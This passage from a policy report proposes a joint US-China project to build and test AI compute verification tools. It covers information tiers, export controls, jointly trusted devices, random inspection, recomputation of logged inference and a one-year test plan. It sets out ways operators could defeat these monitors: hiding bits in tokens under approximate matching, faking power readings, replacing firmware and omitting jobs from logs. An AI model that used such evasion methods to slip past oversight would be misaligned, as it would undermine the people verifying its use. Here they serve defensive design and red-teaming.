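China has generally supported a central role for the UN in governing AI. The United States voted against the appointment of the members of the UN's AI panel in February 2026, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that the administration has not softened its position. A mandate from the panel would therefore face American opposition from the start. The panel could still usefully review what an expert group published.

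There is a case for seeking a mandate from the General Assembly itself. VERTIC held workshops in Vienna and Pretoria in April 2017 on whether to copy the seismologists' model for verifying nuclear disarmament. Participants thought a General Assembly mandate would give every state a share in the group, make it more legitimate, and perhaps provide long-term funding. But the 33 participants came from 11 countries in Europe and Africa, so neither the United States nor China was represented. Joint AI verification research also needs the active participation of those two states more than it needs legitimacy with 190.

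As sole sponsor, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and has since launched in Shanghai, would have the same credibility problem in Washington that Sandia has in Beijing. Chinese engineers could take part easily, and developing countries might welcome a group that met there. But *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that some people in Washington see the organisation as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, thinks the organisation's launch has reinforced the impression that the two countries are building competing institutions. An American laboratory would have trouble explaining to Congress why it had sent staff to Shanghai under the organisation's auspices. The organisation could still fund Chinese participation or publicise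 results.

The most practical sponsor is probably the US-China AI dialogue. Like MacCarthy and Schonander, Xiao recommends regular technical contact between the two countries, through a joint working group within the dialogue. The two governments could widen the group's remit to include verification tools. Xiao admits that Beijing has not set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue and that the American side has proposed much of the agenda. A specific Chinese request for such a group would help correct that, and Washington would find it harder to dismiss as a bid for influence than an invitation to Shanghai.

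A purely bilateral group would be as fragile as the trade talks it depended on, so inviting a few other countries would help. Sweden and Norway provided the chairman, the secretary and much of the research in 1976, and states such as Singapore or Switzerland could do the same now. If the dialogue lapsed, their experts could keep the records and continue the technical work until the two governments returned.

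The mandate could be short. It should allow research and trials but no negotiation, run for at least five years, and let the group choose a chair who can serve throughout. It should also require a first trial within a year, even a crude one in which participants exchange only a few numbers, as the seismologists did in 1984.

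## Rules for people, information and jointly trusted equipment

Any venue, whether a university workshop or a commission in Vienna, needs written rules before engineers arrive. The founders should write the rules on information first, because what participants are allowed to know affects which export laws apply, how the equipment must work and whom the venue can admit.

### Three tiers of information

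Everything the project handles can go into one of three tiers.

| Tier | AI examples | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Wording of claims; device designs, source code and parts lists; test plans; results, including failures | Anyone |
| Shared | Attacks that nobody has fixed yet; photographs of seals; raw readings from the venue's own test machines | Named participants from both sides |
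| Owner-only | Weights of unreleased models; training and customer data; chip blueprints; secret keys; each state's own hacking methods | The owner alone; others receive only an agreed answer |

Two default rules would prevent many arguments. The joint team publishes anything it produces unless somebody gives a written reason not to within, say, 30 days. Anything one side brings in is owner-only until that side releases it. Items in the shared tier also need an expiry date, because otherwise embarrassing results would gradually accumulate there. For example, the team might keep an attack on a network tap to itself for 90 days while it works on a fix, then publish both.

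Sorting items one at a time can miss what they reveal together. Suppose a company publishes that a training run took 10²⁴ operations, and a separate power log shows that 1,000 chips worked on it for 30 days. Anyone with both figures can work out that each chip did about 3.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That rate shows how well the company uses its hardware, which it may regard as a trade secret. One person from each side should therefore compare every release with what is already public.

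Device designs belong in the published tier wherever possible. Cryptographers follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Publishing the design of a network tap that meets this standard does little to weaken its security. Engineers in Beijing, Washington and elsewhere can then look for flaws without entering a shared laboratory, and visitors to the laboratory have fewer secrets to steal.

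But operators should not know in advance what a tool will check. If they knew which jobs the verifier would recompute, they could keep accurate records for those jobs alone. Harack and colleagues include transparent infrastructure with secret test content among their best practices for verification. For recomputation, this means everyone can know how jobs are randomly selected, but nobody learns which jobs were selected until the operator has handed over fingerprints of its records. Openness is also limited to the jointly built device, because Nvidia and Huawei will not publish the designs of the chips it connects to.

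### American law on sharing knowledge

American export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. In *Deemed exports*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, defines a deemed export as sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's country. An American engineer who explains a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague in California may therefore need a licence. Upadhyay (2026), in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, warns technology companies that routine access at work can count as a deemed export.

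The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States. For everyone else, permanent residence can matter more than citizenship. In an example from BIS, an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain counts as British for licensing, even while visiting Germany or the United States. A venue should therefore ask its engineers about both their citizenship and their permanent residence.

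In a third country, releasing technology under American export controls to a national of another country can count as a deemed re-export. This can happen through remote access, without any shipment, according to Stony Brook University's *Deemed Re-Exports*. A laboratory in Singapore that gave a Chinese engineer a password to controlled source code might need American permission.

The main exemption is for fundamental research. Section 734.8 of the export regulations, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, exempts results that the researchers intend to publish. It does not exempt controlled technology that somebody gives them for the research. For example, a joint team can normally write a program for classifying power readings without a licence if it intends to publish the program. If Nvidia gave the team unpublished details of its chip connections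 to help it design a tap, that could require a licence, even if the team later published the tap's design.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), researchers can send drafts to foreign co-authors and to others doing fundamental research before publication. Encryption software, which most verification tools will contain, needs more care because it can remain subject to export controls after publication unless its authors meet extra conditions.

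LBNL, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tells its researchers that the exemption covers only technical data, and only if they have accepted no limits on publication and no citizenship-based limits on who may join the team. Reviews that only check for a sponsor's proprietary information are generally acceptable. But a project would probably lose the exemption if a government could veto its papers or if certain posts were reserved for Americans. Even the 90-day delay on publishing attacks could leave those attacks outside the exemption until the delay ended.

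A founder can deal with this by running two legally separate projects. One would be open to any qualified engineer and publish everything. The other would handle the shared tier under licences from the start. Mixing the two could bring the open work under the same controls.

The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* is stricter still, advising staff that the exemption does not cover controlled equipment, research outside the United States or work with parties on government blacklists. The main clause of section 734.8 does not mention location, so a founder abroad should ask BIS for a written opinion rather than rely on either reading. Permission to ship the chips themselves is a separate matter.

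### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, according to MOFCOM's official announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The bans and licence requirements are still a draft, on which the public could comment until 15 November. But since 16 October, and until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must register it first. This also applies to exports that had begun but were not complete.

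The exporter has to register before transferring ownership of a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad or coming under foreign control. The ministry can require registration in other cases. On the form, the exporter identifies the sender and recipient and gives the technology's destination, purpose and approximate value. Registration can be quick, at least for well-known companies. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

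The draft excludes technology that papers or open-source releases have already made public. A Chinese institute would still need a licence to publish the code of a listed technology for the first time, but the commerce ministry told Xinhua that it would grant such licences automatically, almost as soon as the exporter applied. It would do the same for joint research that uses overseas resources and for work on international standards. Both categories could fit a verification project well, but the ministry has not said whether they would. The ministry also promises extra help with technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so a host state's membership could make some transfers easier.

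The draft could make red-teaming harder. It would restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws, and ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code. A Chinese red team could perhaps report a flaw in a tap but not bring the AI system that found it. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, but that technology belongs in the owner-only tier anyway.

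American restrictions depend on who receives the knowledge, while the Chinese ministry says the main question is whether restricted technology leaves China. Installing a restricted Chinese model on a venue's servers abroad would therefore need a licence, but using it over the internet would not. Remote use is not enough to test a network tap, so early tests are simplest with models whose weights are already public.

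### A device that both sides must trust

Arms control specialists use "certification" for the owner's check that a device leaks nothing, and "authentication" for the verifier's check that its readings are true. The two are hard to reconcile because the verifier would like to take the device home afterwards and examine its memory, but the owner will not want it to leave once it has been near secret data.

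The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. They wanted IAEA inspectors to be able to confirm that plutonium from surplus warheads stayed out of new weapons, even while it was still in the form of warhead parts. Ordinary detectors would have shown the inspectors secret details of the warhead design.

The specialists decided to measure only a few agreed properties, called attributes, behind an information barrier. In AVNG, a prototype that Russian engineers built, detectors recorded gamma rays and neutrons from a closed container. A computer in a shielded cabinet then checked three things:

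- whether the container held plutonium
- whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, which indicates weapons-grade material
- whether the plutonium weighed more than 2 kilograms

The inspectors saw only red or green lights. To check that the machine worked, they could first measure unclassified plutonium in an open mode that displayed the full readings. If anyone opened the cabinet during a classified measurement, a watchdog circuit cut the power.

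In August 2000, American specialists used a real weapon component to demonstrate a related system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos. The Russians demonstrated AVNG in the closed city of Sarov in 2009, seven years after the Initiative had ended. By then the political opportunity had passed. The parties had drafted much of a model agreement, but neither country ever placed warhead material under the scheme.

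Authentication was the hardest technical problem. The equipment would have stayed in the inspected country, whose security officers would not have let inspectors remove a computer that had measured a warhead part. The inspectors could not rule out a hidden switch that turned the lights green on command. Tests in open mode might not have found one, because a cheat could leave the switch off until the secret measurement. A network tap that has recorded traffic from an unreleased model would raise the same problem.

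Even an information barrier that works as designed can leak information if people use it too often. Suppose a device reports whether a training run exceeded a given number of operations, and the verifier may choose the number. Each answer can halve the range of possible values, so 20 answers can narrow it to about a millionth of its original width (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). The two sides should therefore fix the threshold in advance and limit how many times anyone can query the device.

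Britain and Norway began the UK-Norway Initiative in 2007 and designed an information barrier together from the start. They used simple, fairly cheap electronics that both could examine. Britain could not show its warheads to a country without nuclear weapons, so the partners tested their methods on an imaginary warhead. In a June 2009 exercise in Norway, the Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state and the British played the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. The inspectors used seals and cameras to track it through a mock dismantlement, and the barrier confirmed its presence without displaying the readings. The partners later built a version to detect plutonium.

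Swapping roles made the British think like suspicious visitors and the Norwegians like anxious hosts. American and Chinese engineers could also swap roles cheaply, using a public model in place of a secret one.

Inspectors in the exercise could follow the object from the moment its owner presented it, but could not prove that a declared warhead was real. Similarly, AI verifiers could follow every chip on a register for years without learning about a cluster that the state had never declared. Joint design did not fully solve authentication either, because the device still had to spend time in the host's custody.

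Under the Open Skies Treaty, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the observed country can either inspect a visiting aircraft before it flies, to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors, or supply its own aircraft. An AI project could similarly let the host choose between inspecting the visitors' devices and supplying its own. But if the host supplies the devices, the visitors need a way to check them.

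### Choosing devices at random

One solution is to build many identical devices and destroy some of them in inspection. Because neither side can take home a tap that has recorded secrets, both can instead take apart unused copies from the same batch. If the two sides pick these copies at random after delivery, a saboteur cannot know which ones will escape inspection.

Suppose that a batch of 50 contains 5 altered devices and the inspectors take apart 10 at random. The chance that the first is unaltered is 45/50. If it is, the chance for the second is 44/49, and so on down to 36/41 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a chance of about 0.31 that all ten are unaltered, so the inspectors have about a 69 percent chance of finding at least one altered device. To reach 95 percent, they have to take apart 22, leaving 28 for use.

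This assumes that the inspectors always recognise an altered device when they open it. That is optimistic, because a saboteur may have changed a few transistors inside a chip. The table also shows the case where they recognise only half of the altered devices they open. The last column is for a saboteur who alters only one device, again assuming perfect recognition.

| Devices taken apart, out of 50 | 5 altered, always recognised | 5 altered, recognised half the time | 1 altered, always recognised |
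|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 42% | 20% |
| 22 | 95% | 72% | 44% |
| 30 | 99% | 84% | 60% |

Random selection therefore works well against widespread tampering but poorly against a single altered device. That one device might be enough if the saboteur could choose where to install it, so the two sides should also draw lots to decide where each remaining device goes. Placing two devices from different batches on the most important cables would also help.

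Neither side should control the draw. Each could choose a secret number and give the other a cryptographic fingerprint of it. Both would then reveal their numbers, check them against the fingerprints and use the sum to select the devices. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random and both reveal them. If one side refuses to reveal its number, the other should treat the whole batch as suspect.

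After the draw, the selected devices go straight into use or into storage under seals from both sides. If that custody is broken, the batch must be inspected again.

### Who comes in and how they leave

Universities and companies already have procedures for checking foreign partners. Bucknall and colleagues describe the usual ones, which include asking about military links and comparing names with sanctions lists. They point out that these procedures rarely deal with the risks of a particular technology. For example, a sanctions check will not show that a visitor specialises in hiding back doors in chips.

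Each side should nominate its own engineers and send the other a short file on each, listing employers, recent research and any government or military posts. The other side could have 30 days to object. It should not have to reveal the intelligence behind an objection, but each side could have only a limited number of unexplained refusals a year, so that neither can block the whole team. Visas and laboratory entry rules still apply, so project approval does not guarantee admission to an American laboratory.

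Inside the venue, nobody should be alone with a joint device. One engineer from each side should be present whenever somebody opens a storage room, and both should sign the log. Phones and personal laptops stay outside. The project supplies tools, notebooks and computers, which stay in the venue overnight. The same rules should apply to both sides and to the host's staff, including cleaners and technicians.

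Visits to a working data centre need more preparation. The two sides should agree beforehand on the route, the machines to be examined and the questions the visitors need answered. The host can cover screens or labels and close off a room, but it then has to offer another way to answer any question this leaves open. For example, if visitors cannot enter a room that might contain extra accelerators, they could measure the power and cooling going into it. Escorts should understand the technology well enough to recognise harmless requests, because an escort who refuses everything can waste a visit that took months to arrange.

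Engineers should expect their own governments to question them when they get home. A ban on this would be impossible to enforce, so the project has to limit what people see. Departing staff hand back their passes and equipment, and their colleagues change any passwords or keys the departing staff knew. Former staff must still protect shared information until its expiry date. Only the few who have handled another party's owner-only material should face limits on their next job, and the project should pay them while those limits apply.

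Each departing engineer should also receive a signed record of the rooms, devices and information they had access to. This would give an accused engineer evidence beyond their own denial, though it might not have ended the suspicion that Chinese scientists faced after the Cox Report.

### After a suspected leak

Sooner or later somebody will suspect a leak, and the two sides will find it much harder to agree on a procedure in the middle of a scandal. The charter could set one out in advance:

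1. Anyone who suspects a leak tells a named security officer on each side within 24 hours. The report says what may have leaked but does not repeat it.
2. The officers stop work on the affected device or data and put both sides' seals on the equipment and logs. Unrelated work continues.
3. Each side limits the damage by replacing keys, withdrawing exposed devices and warning any company whose information is at risk.
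4. Investigators from both sides, with one from a third country, establish who had access. They have 30 days for a first report and can ask for more time once.
5. The report separates what the evidence supports from what remains unknown. It treats an accident, a broken rule and deliberate theft differently.
6. The charter sets a response for each, from retraining to removing a person or closing one part of the project. The sides publish a short joint statement, or separate ones if they cannot agree.
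7. Work resumes on a fixed date unless one government objects in writing. An objection pauses only the affected part and expires after 90 days unless that government renews it.

The investigators should first ask whether the information could have come from the project. If logs show that the missing material was never at the venue, the investigators can say so within days, before a politician makes the project the obvious suspect. If it was there, they can at least name the devices and people involved instead of suspecting everyone.

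National police and security services will run their own inquiries, and no charter can stop them. They may refuse to share evidence with a rival. The project should therefore let an accused engineer step aside on full pay without treating this as an admission of guilt. Each side should have a trained deputy for every important post so that work can continue during an absence.

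## Obtaining AI hardware and running a first joint test

Besides good rules, a joint project needs AI accelerators that its engineers may open, rewire and occasionally break. Fist, Khan and colleagues call access to advanced hardware a major bottleneck for building prototypes in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They also note that barely 50 people worldwide work on AI verification, even by some optimistic counts. Even a small joint project could therefore add a lot to the field.

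### Four sizes of test bed

Much early research needs only a server or two. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, used Nvidia chips from two commercial rental services to study whether a verifier can reproduce a model's calculations exactly. The same type of chip gave bit-for-bit identical results at both services when the software and settings matched. Two teams on different continents could therefore start comparing results without shipping any hardware.

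Renters usually cannot cut into cables, fit sensors to the power supply or seal the doors, so the next stage requires a rack that the project controls. There, engineers can test whether tools that work separately also work together, and attackers can try to defeat the tools by hand.

Large AI jobs run on many servers at once, which a single rack cannot reproduce. Nvidia's standard building block for H200 clusters has 32 servers, or 256 accelerators. An H200 server from Cisco has eight network cards for traffic to other servers and two for outside traffic. With one connection per card, 32 such servers have 320 connections to tap, and a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would have 125,000. As Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, engineers can place taps inside a data centre or only where it connects to the outside. Tapping only the outside connections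 would need a fifth as many taps here, but the verifier would not see what the servers send one another.

In the last stage, an operator lets engineers install the tools alongside real workloads in part of its data centre. The table uses prices that Fist and colleagues gave in summer 2026.

| Stage | Typical hardware | What it can test | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few servers | One or two, with eight accelerators each | Recomputation, memory wipes, power readings | Hundreds of thousands of dollars per server |
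| Instrumented rack | Two to four servers with taps, sensors and seals | Whether the tools work together and resist physical attack | As above per server; over $3 million for a newer system sold as a complete rack |
| Cluster with real networking | About 32 servers | Jobs spread over many machines | Tens of millions of dollars for an ideal cluster |
| Part of a working data centre | A few of the operator's own racks | Whether the tools disrupt customers and staff can maintain them | Mostly staff time and lost capacity |

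The monitoring devices should cost much less than the computers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that developing a demonstration network tap would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts.

### Buying, renting and borrowing

Buying the hardware gives engineers the most freedom. They can take a server apart, and the two sides can keep it under joint seals between sessions. But the project has to pay in advance for machines that will soon be out of date.

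Renting is faster than buying and suits work on software. The project should rent whole machines, because other customers' jobs on a shared machine would disturb the power readings. Rents change quickly, so a founder needs fresh quotes to compare renting with buying. If a server cost $300,000 to buy and $25 an hour to rent, renting would be cheaper for the first 12,000 hours, or about 16 months of continuous use. The main drawback is that the rental company keeps custody of the machine, so it can enter the room, replace a part or update the software without telling anyone.

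Public supercomputers can be very cheap for researchers. *EuroHPC Compute Grant*, a team member's account, describes an award of 60,000 server-hours over six months on MeluXina, a European Union supercomputer in Luxembourg. That is enough to run about 14 servers continuously. The team put the award's commercial value at about $300,000, or $5 an hour for a server with older Nvidia A100 chips. But a supercomputer's managers are unlikely to let visitors attach experimental devices to machines that hundreds of other scientists use. Some public machines are also closed to one side. The US Energy Department (DOE) says its AI test beds include a SambaNova computer at Lawrence Livermore, where Chinese engineers would need a waiver.

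Agreements with companies could provide larger machines. Fist and colleagues propose an American consortium of government, industry and charities that would ask AI developers and cloud companies to donate hardware for shared test beds. The consortium would help the American side, but China would have little reason to regard its test beds as neutral. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying £50 million for a test bed where start-ups can try new components in complete AI racks, according to ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab*. The test bed is not meant for verification, but tap designers need racks that accept other people's hardware. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers researchers free space in a data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they promise to publish, but does not guarantee any accelerators.

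A donor can also take its machines back, perhaps after an embarrassing result. The agreement should therefore transfer ownership or set a loan period longer than the test, and give the donor no say over publication. For a first joint test, the two sides would do best to rehearse on rented machines and then buy the racks. They can approach companies about a cluster once they have results to show.

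### What only the maker can supply

Some information is very hard to get without the chipmaker's help. The clearest example is firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device. Outsiders can record which version a chip reports, but they usually cannot read the source code or run their own version. DataQI's *NVIDIA Confidential Computing*, a vendor's account of its own work, describes H100 servers that would not start with their security features on. Engineers from Intel and the server maker Supermicro helped trace the fault to mismatched firmware, which had no documented fix.

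Engineers can work out other details, but this takes time. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts an Nvidia chip's results, so that a verifier would not need the same chip. Some of the chip's arithmetic units round numbers in non-standard ways. For one operation, he had to record the chip's output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table. He also relied on other researchers' studies of how the chips add numbers. Nvidia could presumably have provided much of this in a document.

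Nvidia or Huawei might refuse because the details could help competitors and hackers, and because answering questions takes engineers away from paying customers. Customers may also suspect that a company that helps with monitoring has put a back door in its chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied there were any.

A project is more likely to get approval for a narrow request, such as one for fingerprints of each official firmware version, notice of updates, and written answers to questions about rounding and power use. The answers should be public, or at least go to both sides, because a tool that relies on information only the American team has would not convince the Chinese team.

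### Why the tools must also work on Chinese chips

An agreement would cover Chinese data centres, which contain a growing number of Chinese accelerators. A tool that works only on Nvidia chips could not check them, and Beijing could fairly object that the tool had been designed around American technology.

A tool's success on Nvidia chips is weak evidence of how it will perform on a Huawei Ascend. A chip's hardware fixes the order in which its smallest arithmetic units add numbers, and a different order gives slightly different rounding. Cankaya found such differences even between Nvidia chip models, and the program that predicts results covers only Nvidia hardware, so somebody would have to study the Ascend in the same way. Huawei said in 2025 that it would open-source the software for programming its Ascend chips, which should help. Power sensors and taps also need recalibrating because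 the chips draw power and exchange data differently.

### Checks before equipment or people arrive

Export permission can change faster than a laboratory can install a rack. Fist and colleagues noted in the summer of 2026 that Washington had approved sales of H200s to China, but by mid-November the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips again. The host should check the following before signing a contract and again just before shipping:

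- which licence each accelerator, network card and spare part needs to enter the country, and to leave it again
- whether any participating institution, or its parent company, is on a restricted list
- whether each user, including those who log in from abroad, may use the machines and see the technical documents
- whether American participants may work with the Huawei chips, since BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend models anywhere could break American export rules
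- whether Chinese software has to be registered or licensed before it leaves China

### Amodo's pilot and Lucid's test bed

Two firms have fitted, or are fitting, verification tools to real accelerators. One of them, Amodo Design, is building a pilot that combines network taps with a recomputation method called DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s.

A language model produces one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It scores every possible token, the software adds a random number to each score, and the token with the highest total comes next. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) has the operator and the verifier generate these random numbers from the same seed, or starting value. The verifier then runs the logged question and answer through a trusted copy of the model. If the verifier would have chosen a different token, the gap between that token's total and the logged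 token's total shows how suspicious the difference is. This takes less computing time than generating the answer again because the verifier can process all the tokens at once.

Even when the operator is honest, rounding occasionally makes the two machines' outputs differ, but over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a heavily compressed version of it. On one model, a small change in how much randomness the software added was harder to detect when the operator and verifier used different Nvidia chips. An Nvidia chip and an Ascend may well differ more than two Nvidia chips do.

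Approximate matching also leaves some room for hidden messages. If one token in 50 could legitimately take either of two values, a cheat could hide one bit in each such token, or about 2.5 megabytes in a billion tokens. Cankaya's exact method would remove most of this room. The operator would record the precise hardware and software, and how many requests the chips processed together at each step. The results would then have to match completely. The method fails with a few programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order, so the two sides would have to exclude those.

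Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a supporting tool that lets a machine prove it has erased its memory. The machine fills the memory with values calculated from a number that the verifier supplies, and the verifier then asks for values from random places. The machine has too little time to recalculate a missing value, so correct answers show that it stored the values. Scaling up from tests on H200 hardware, the firm estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks and could take over 24 hours with them. The firm corrected its first published times because they left out part of a security requirement.

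No public results show how well Amodo's complete pilot catches a cheating operator. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Amodo says in its own review of the field that red-teaming of recomputation has not started.

Lucid, a start-up, plans to do some of that red-teaming within 18 months. It is installing its tools on two servers, with 16 H100s in total, in a research institute's working cluster. The tools are meant to verify where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. A separate processor starts before each server, checks its firmware and signs the power readings. Network equipment limits and records traffic without keeping its contents. Another machine compares all this evidence with the operator's signed list of jobs and issues a receipt.

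The institute plans the attacks, and Lucid does not see the plan in advance. The attackers will try to replace firmware, fake power readings, send data out by hidden routes and open the equipment unnoticed. Before testing begins, Lucid and the institute agree how to publish the results, which must include the failures. One target is to estimate the chips' computing work from their power use to within 10 percent.

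The separation between builder and attacker is the best feature of this design, and a joint project should copy it. But all these details come from Lucid and from an article Amodo published about both firms' work. Neither firm names the institute, the government that funds it or who is paying for the test bed. Chinese engineers would want to know all three before relying on the results. No red-team results from the test bed were public by early December 2026. Lucid itself says the system is not good enough for a treaty and cannot detect work on undeclared machines, and that scaling it to 100,000 accelerators is an unsolved problem.

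### A joint test on matched racks

The first joint test could check a simple claim, that a particular rack ran only the declared inference on a particular day. Two sites would each have an identical rack of two Nvidia servers and two Huawei servers. If each server cost $300,000, the eight would cost $2.4 million. If one site cannot legally receive both kinds of chip, the organisers should choose another, because otherwise they could not tell whether a problem came from the chip or the site.

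The racks would run public models on invented questions. The log would then contain no secrets, so each side could rerun the jobs at home instead of in a mutually trusted data centre. Recomputation normally requires such a centre, which Scher and Thiergart describe as "a tall order", because the machines doing the checks see the operator's secrets.

The shared protocol could work as follows:

1. Both teams publish the list of allowed models and programs, the rules for comparing results, and the number of checks. Any job that changes a model's weights counts as training.
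2. The operator divides the work into jobs of about a minute each. For every job it logs the model, software versions, input, output, seed, number of requests processed together, chips used and running time.
3. Taps record fingerprints of the traffic, and sensors record power use. At the end of the day, the operator hands over fingerprints of the whole log, so it can no longer change an entry.
4. The two sides jointly draw 300 jobs at random from the day's log.
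5. Each side recomputes the 300 jobs on machines it trusts. They use DiFR first, then exact recomputation for any job that looks wrong.
6. Both sides sign the results before a referee from a third country reveals what the rack really did.

The test would run for 20 days at each site. On ten days chosen by the referee, the operator would falsely label some training jobs as inference. The mislabeled jobs would make up 1 percent of the log. The verification teams would not know which days the referee had chosen.

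A red team would then try harder attacks. It might have two members from each rival state and two from other countries, all free to examine the racks and the source code. They could leave jobs out of the log, hide data in the answers, or run undeclared work alongside declared jobs. Fist and colleagues suggest prizes for breaking a mock agreement undetected and for proving that somebody else broke it. These would give team members some reason to report a weakness instead of saving it for their own government. The charter should require the project to publish every successful attack after a short delay for repairs.

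### What 300 checks can show

If 1 percent of the logged jobs are false, 300 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951). The table shows how many checks would be needed for other shares of false jobs.

| Share of logged jobs that are false | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

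The number of checks needed depends on the share of false jobs and hardly on the size of the log, so sampling stays practical even in a large data centre. But the calculation relies on several assumptions.

The log has to be complete, but the taps and power sensors that should reveal missing jobs are much less precise than recomputation. Lucid's target allows power estimates to be wrong by 10 percent, which could hide up to 38 chip-hours of work a day on the 16 Nvidia accelerators in each rack. In a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, an error of that size could hide the work of 10,000 of them. Better power estimates might therefore be more useful than extra recomputation.

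The comparison also has to be reliable. If it detects only half of the false jobs it examines, the chance of catching the operator falls to 78 percent (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰), and the verifier needs 598 checks to get back to 95 percent. False alarms do as much harm. If the comparison wrongly flags 1 percent of honest jobs, an honest operator will face at least one accusation on 95 percent of days. Karvonen and colleagues reported some of their results at that false-alarm rate, so the protocol adds exact recomputation before anyone makes an accusation. If the two steps together wrongly flagged one honest job in 10,000, an honest operator would face an accusation on 3 percent of days.

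Finally, the formula assumes that jobs are of similar size. In real data centres one job may run for a minute and another for a month, and a cheat could put all the training into a few long jobs that a random draw would probably miss. Where sizes vary this much, the verifier should draw chip-hours at random instead of jobs, so that a job using a thousand chip-hours is a thousand times as likely to be picked as a job using one. The formula then applies to the share of chip-hours that is falsely reported.

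The planted violations test whether these assumptions hold. If a site's verifiers have a 95 percent chance of catching the violation on each of ten dishonest days, they should catch nine or ten. Bad luck alone would leave them with seven or fewer only about 1 percent of the time, so a score that low probably means something is wrong with the log, the draw or the comparison.

### A one-year plan

The test could take about a year if both governments allow it. Much of the delay will come before any machine runs.

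| Months | Work | Continue only if |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Sign the protocol, apply for licences and visas, attack the design on paper | Both teams have written permission to use both kinds of chip |
| 3–4 | Exchange logs and recompute jobs on rented machines | The false-alarm rate is below an agreed limit on each kind of chip |
| 5–7 | Buy the racks, install and calibrate the tools | Both teams get the same results at both sites |
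| 8–9 | Run the 20 days with planted violations | The verifiers catch at least eight of the ten at each site |
| 10–11 | Let the red team attack, repair the tools and attack again | The team can explain every successful attack |
| 12 | Publish the results and the complete logs | At least one operator is willing to discuss a trial |

Looking for possible attacks on a design while it is still on paper takes few resources and can save months. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that operators could quickly fit to existing data centres and invites other researchers to criticise its aims and methods before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

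If a stage fails for technical reasons, the teams should repair the tool and repeat the stage once. They should not relax the limit after seeing the results. If exact recomputation is impossible on one kind of chip, the test can continue with approximate matching, but the published claim must be weaker.

### Signs of failure

Delayed access is likely to be the first problem. If one team still lacks visas or passwords two months after the agreed date, the organisers should pause the work at both sites. Otherwise the team with access will make all the design decisions, and the other team will receive a finished tool that it has little reason to trust.

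One-sided staffing can be hard to notice because the list of participants may look balanced. The organisers should count how many people from each side write code, operate the racks and propose attacks. If the Chinese engineers only translate documents, or the Americans only attend meetings, the test is no longer joint. Another warning sign is that one side often replaces its engineers, since newcomers cannot judge a device they did not help to build.

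Repeated delays to the report may be a way of suppressing findings. Each side should therefore hold complete copies of the logs and have the right to publish alone after a fixed date, perhaps 60 days after the test. A red team report with no successful attacks is also suspicious, because early security equipment almost always has flaws. The team may have had too little time or access, or someone may be keeping a flaw secret to use later.

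A tool can also pass every test and be useless because no operator will install it. Wiping a machine's memory for 43 minutes every day would take it out of service 3 percent of the time, which an operator might accept. A 24-hour wipe every week would raise that to 14 percent. Operators will also ask who pays if a tap fails and stops a customer's work. The organisers should ask several American and Chinese data centre companies about these issues in the first two months, while changing the design is still cheap. If all of them refuse a tool for the same reason, engineers should redesign it before anyone pays for a cluster.
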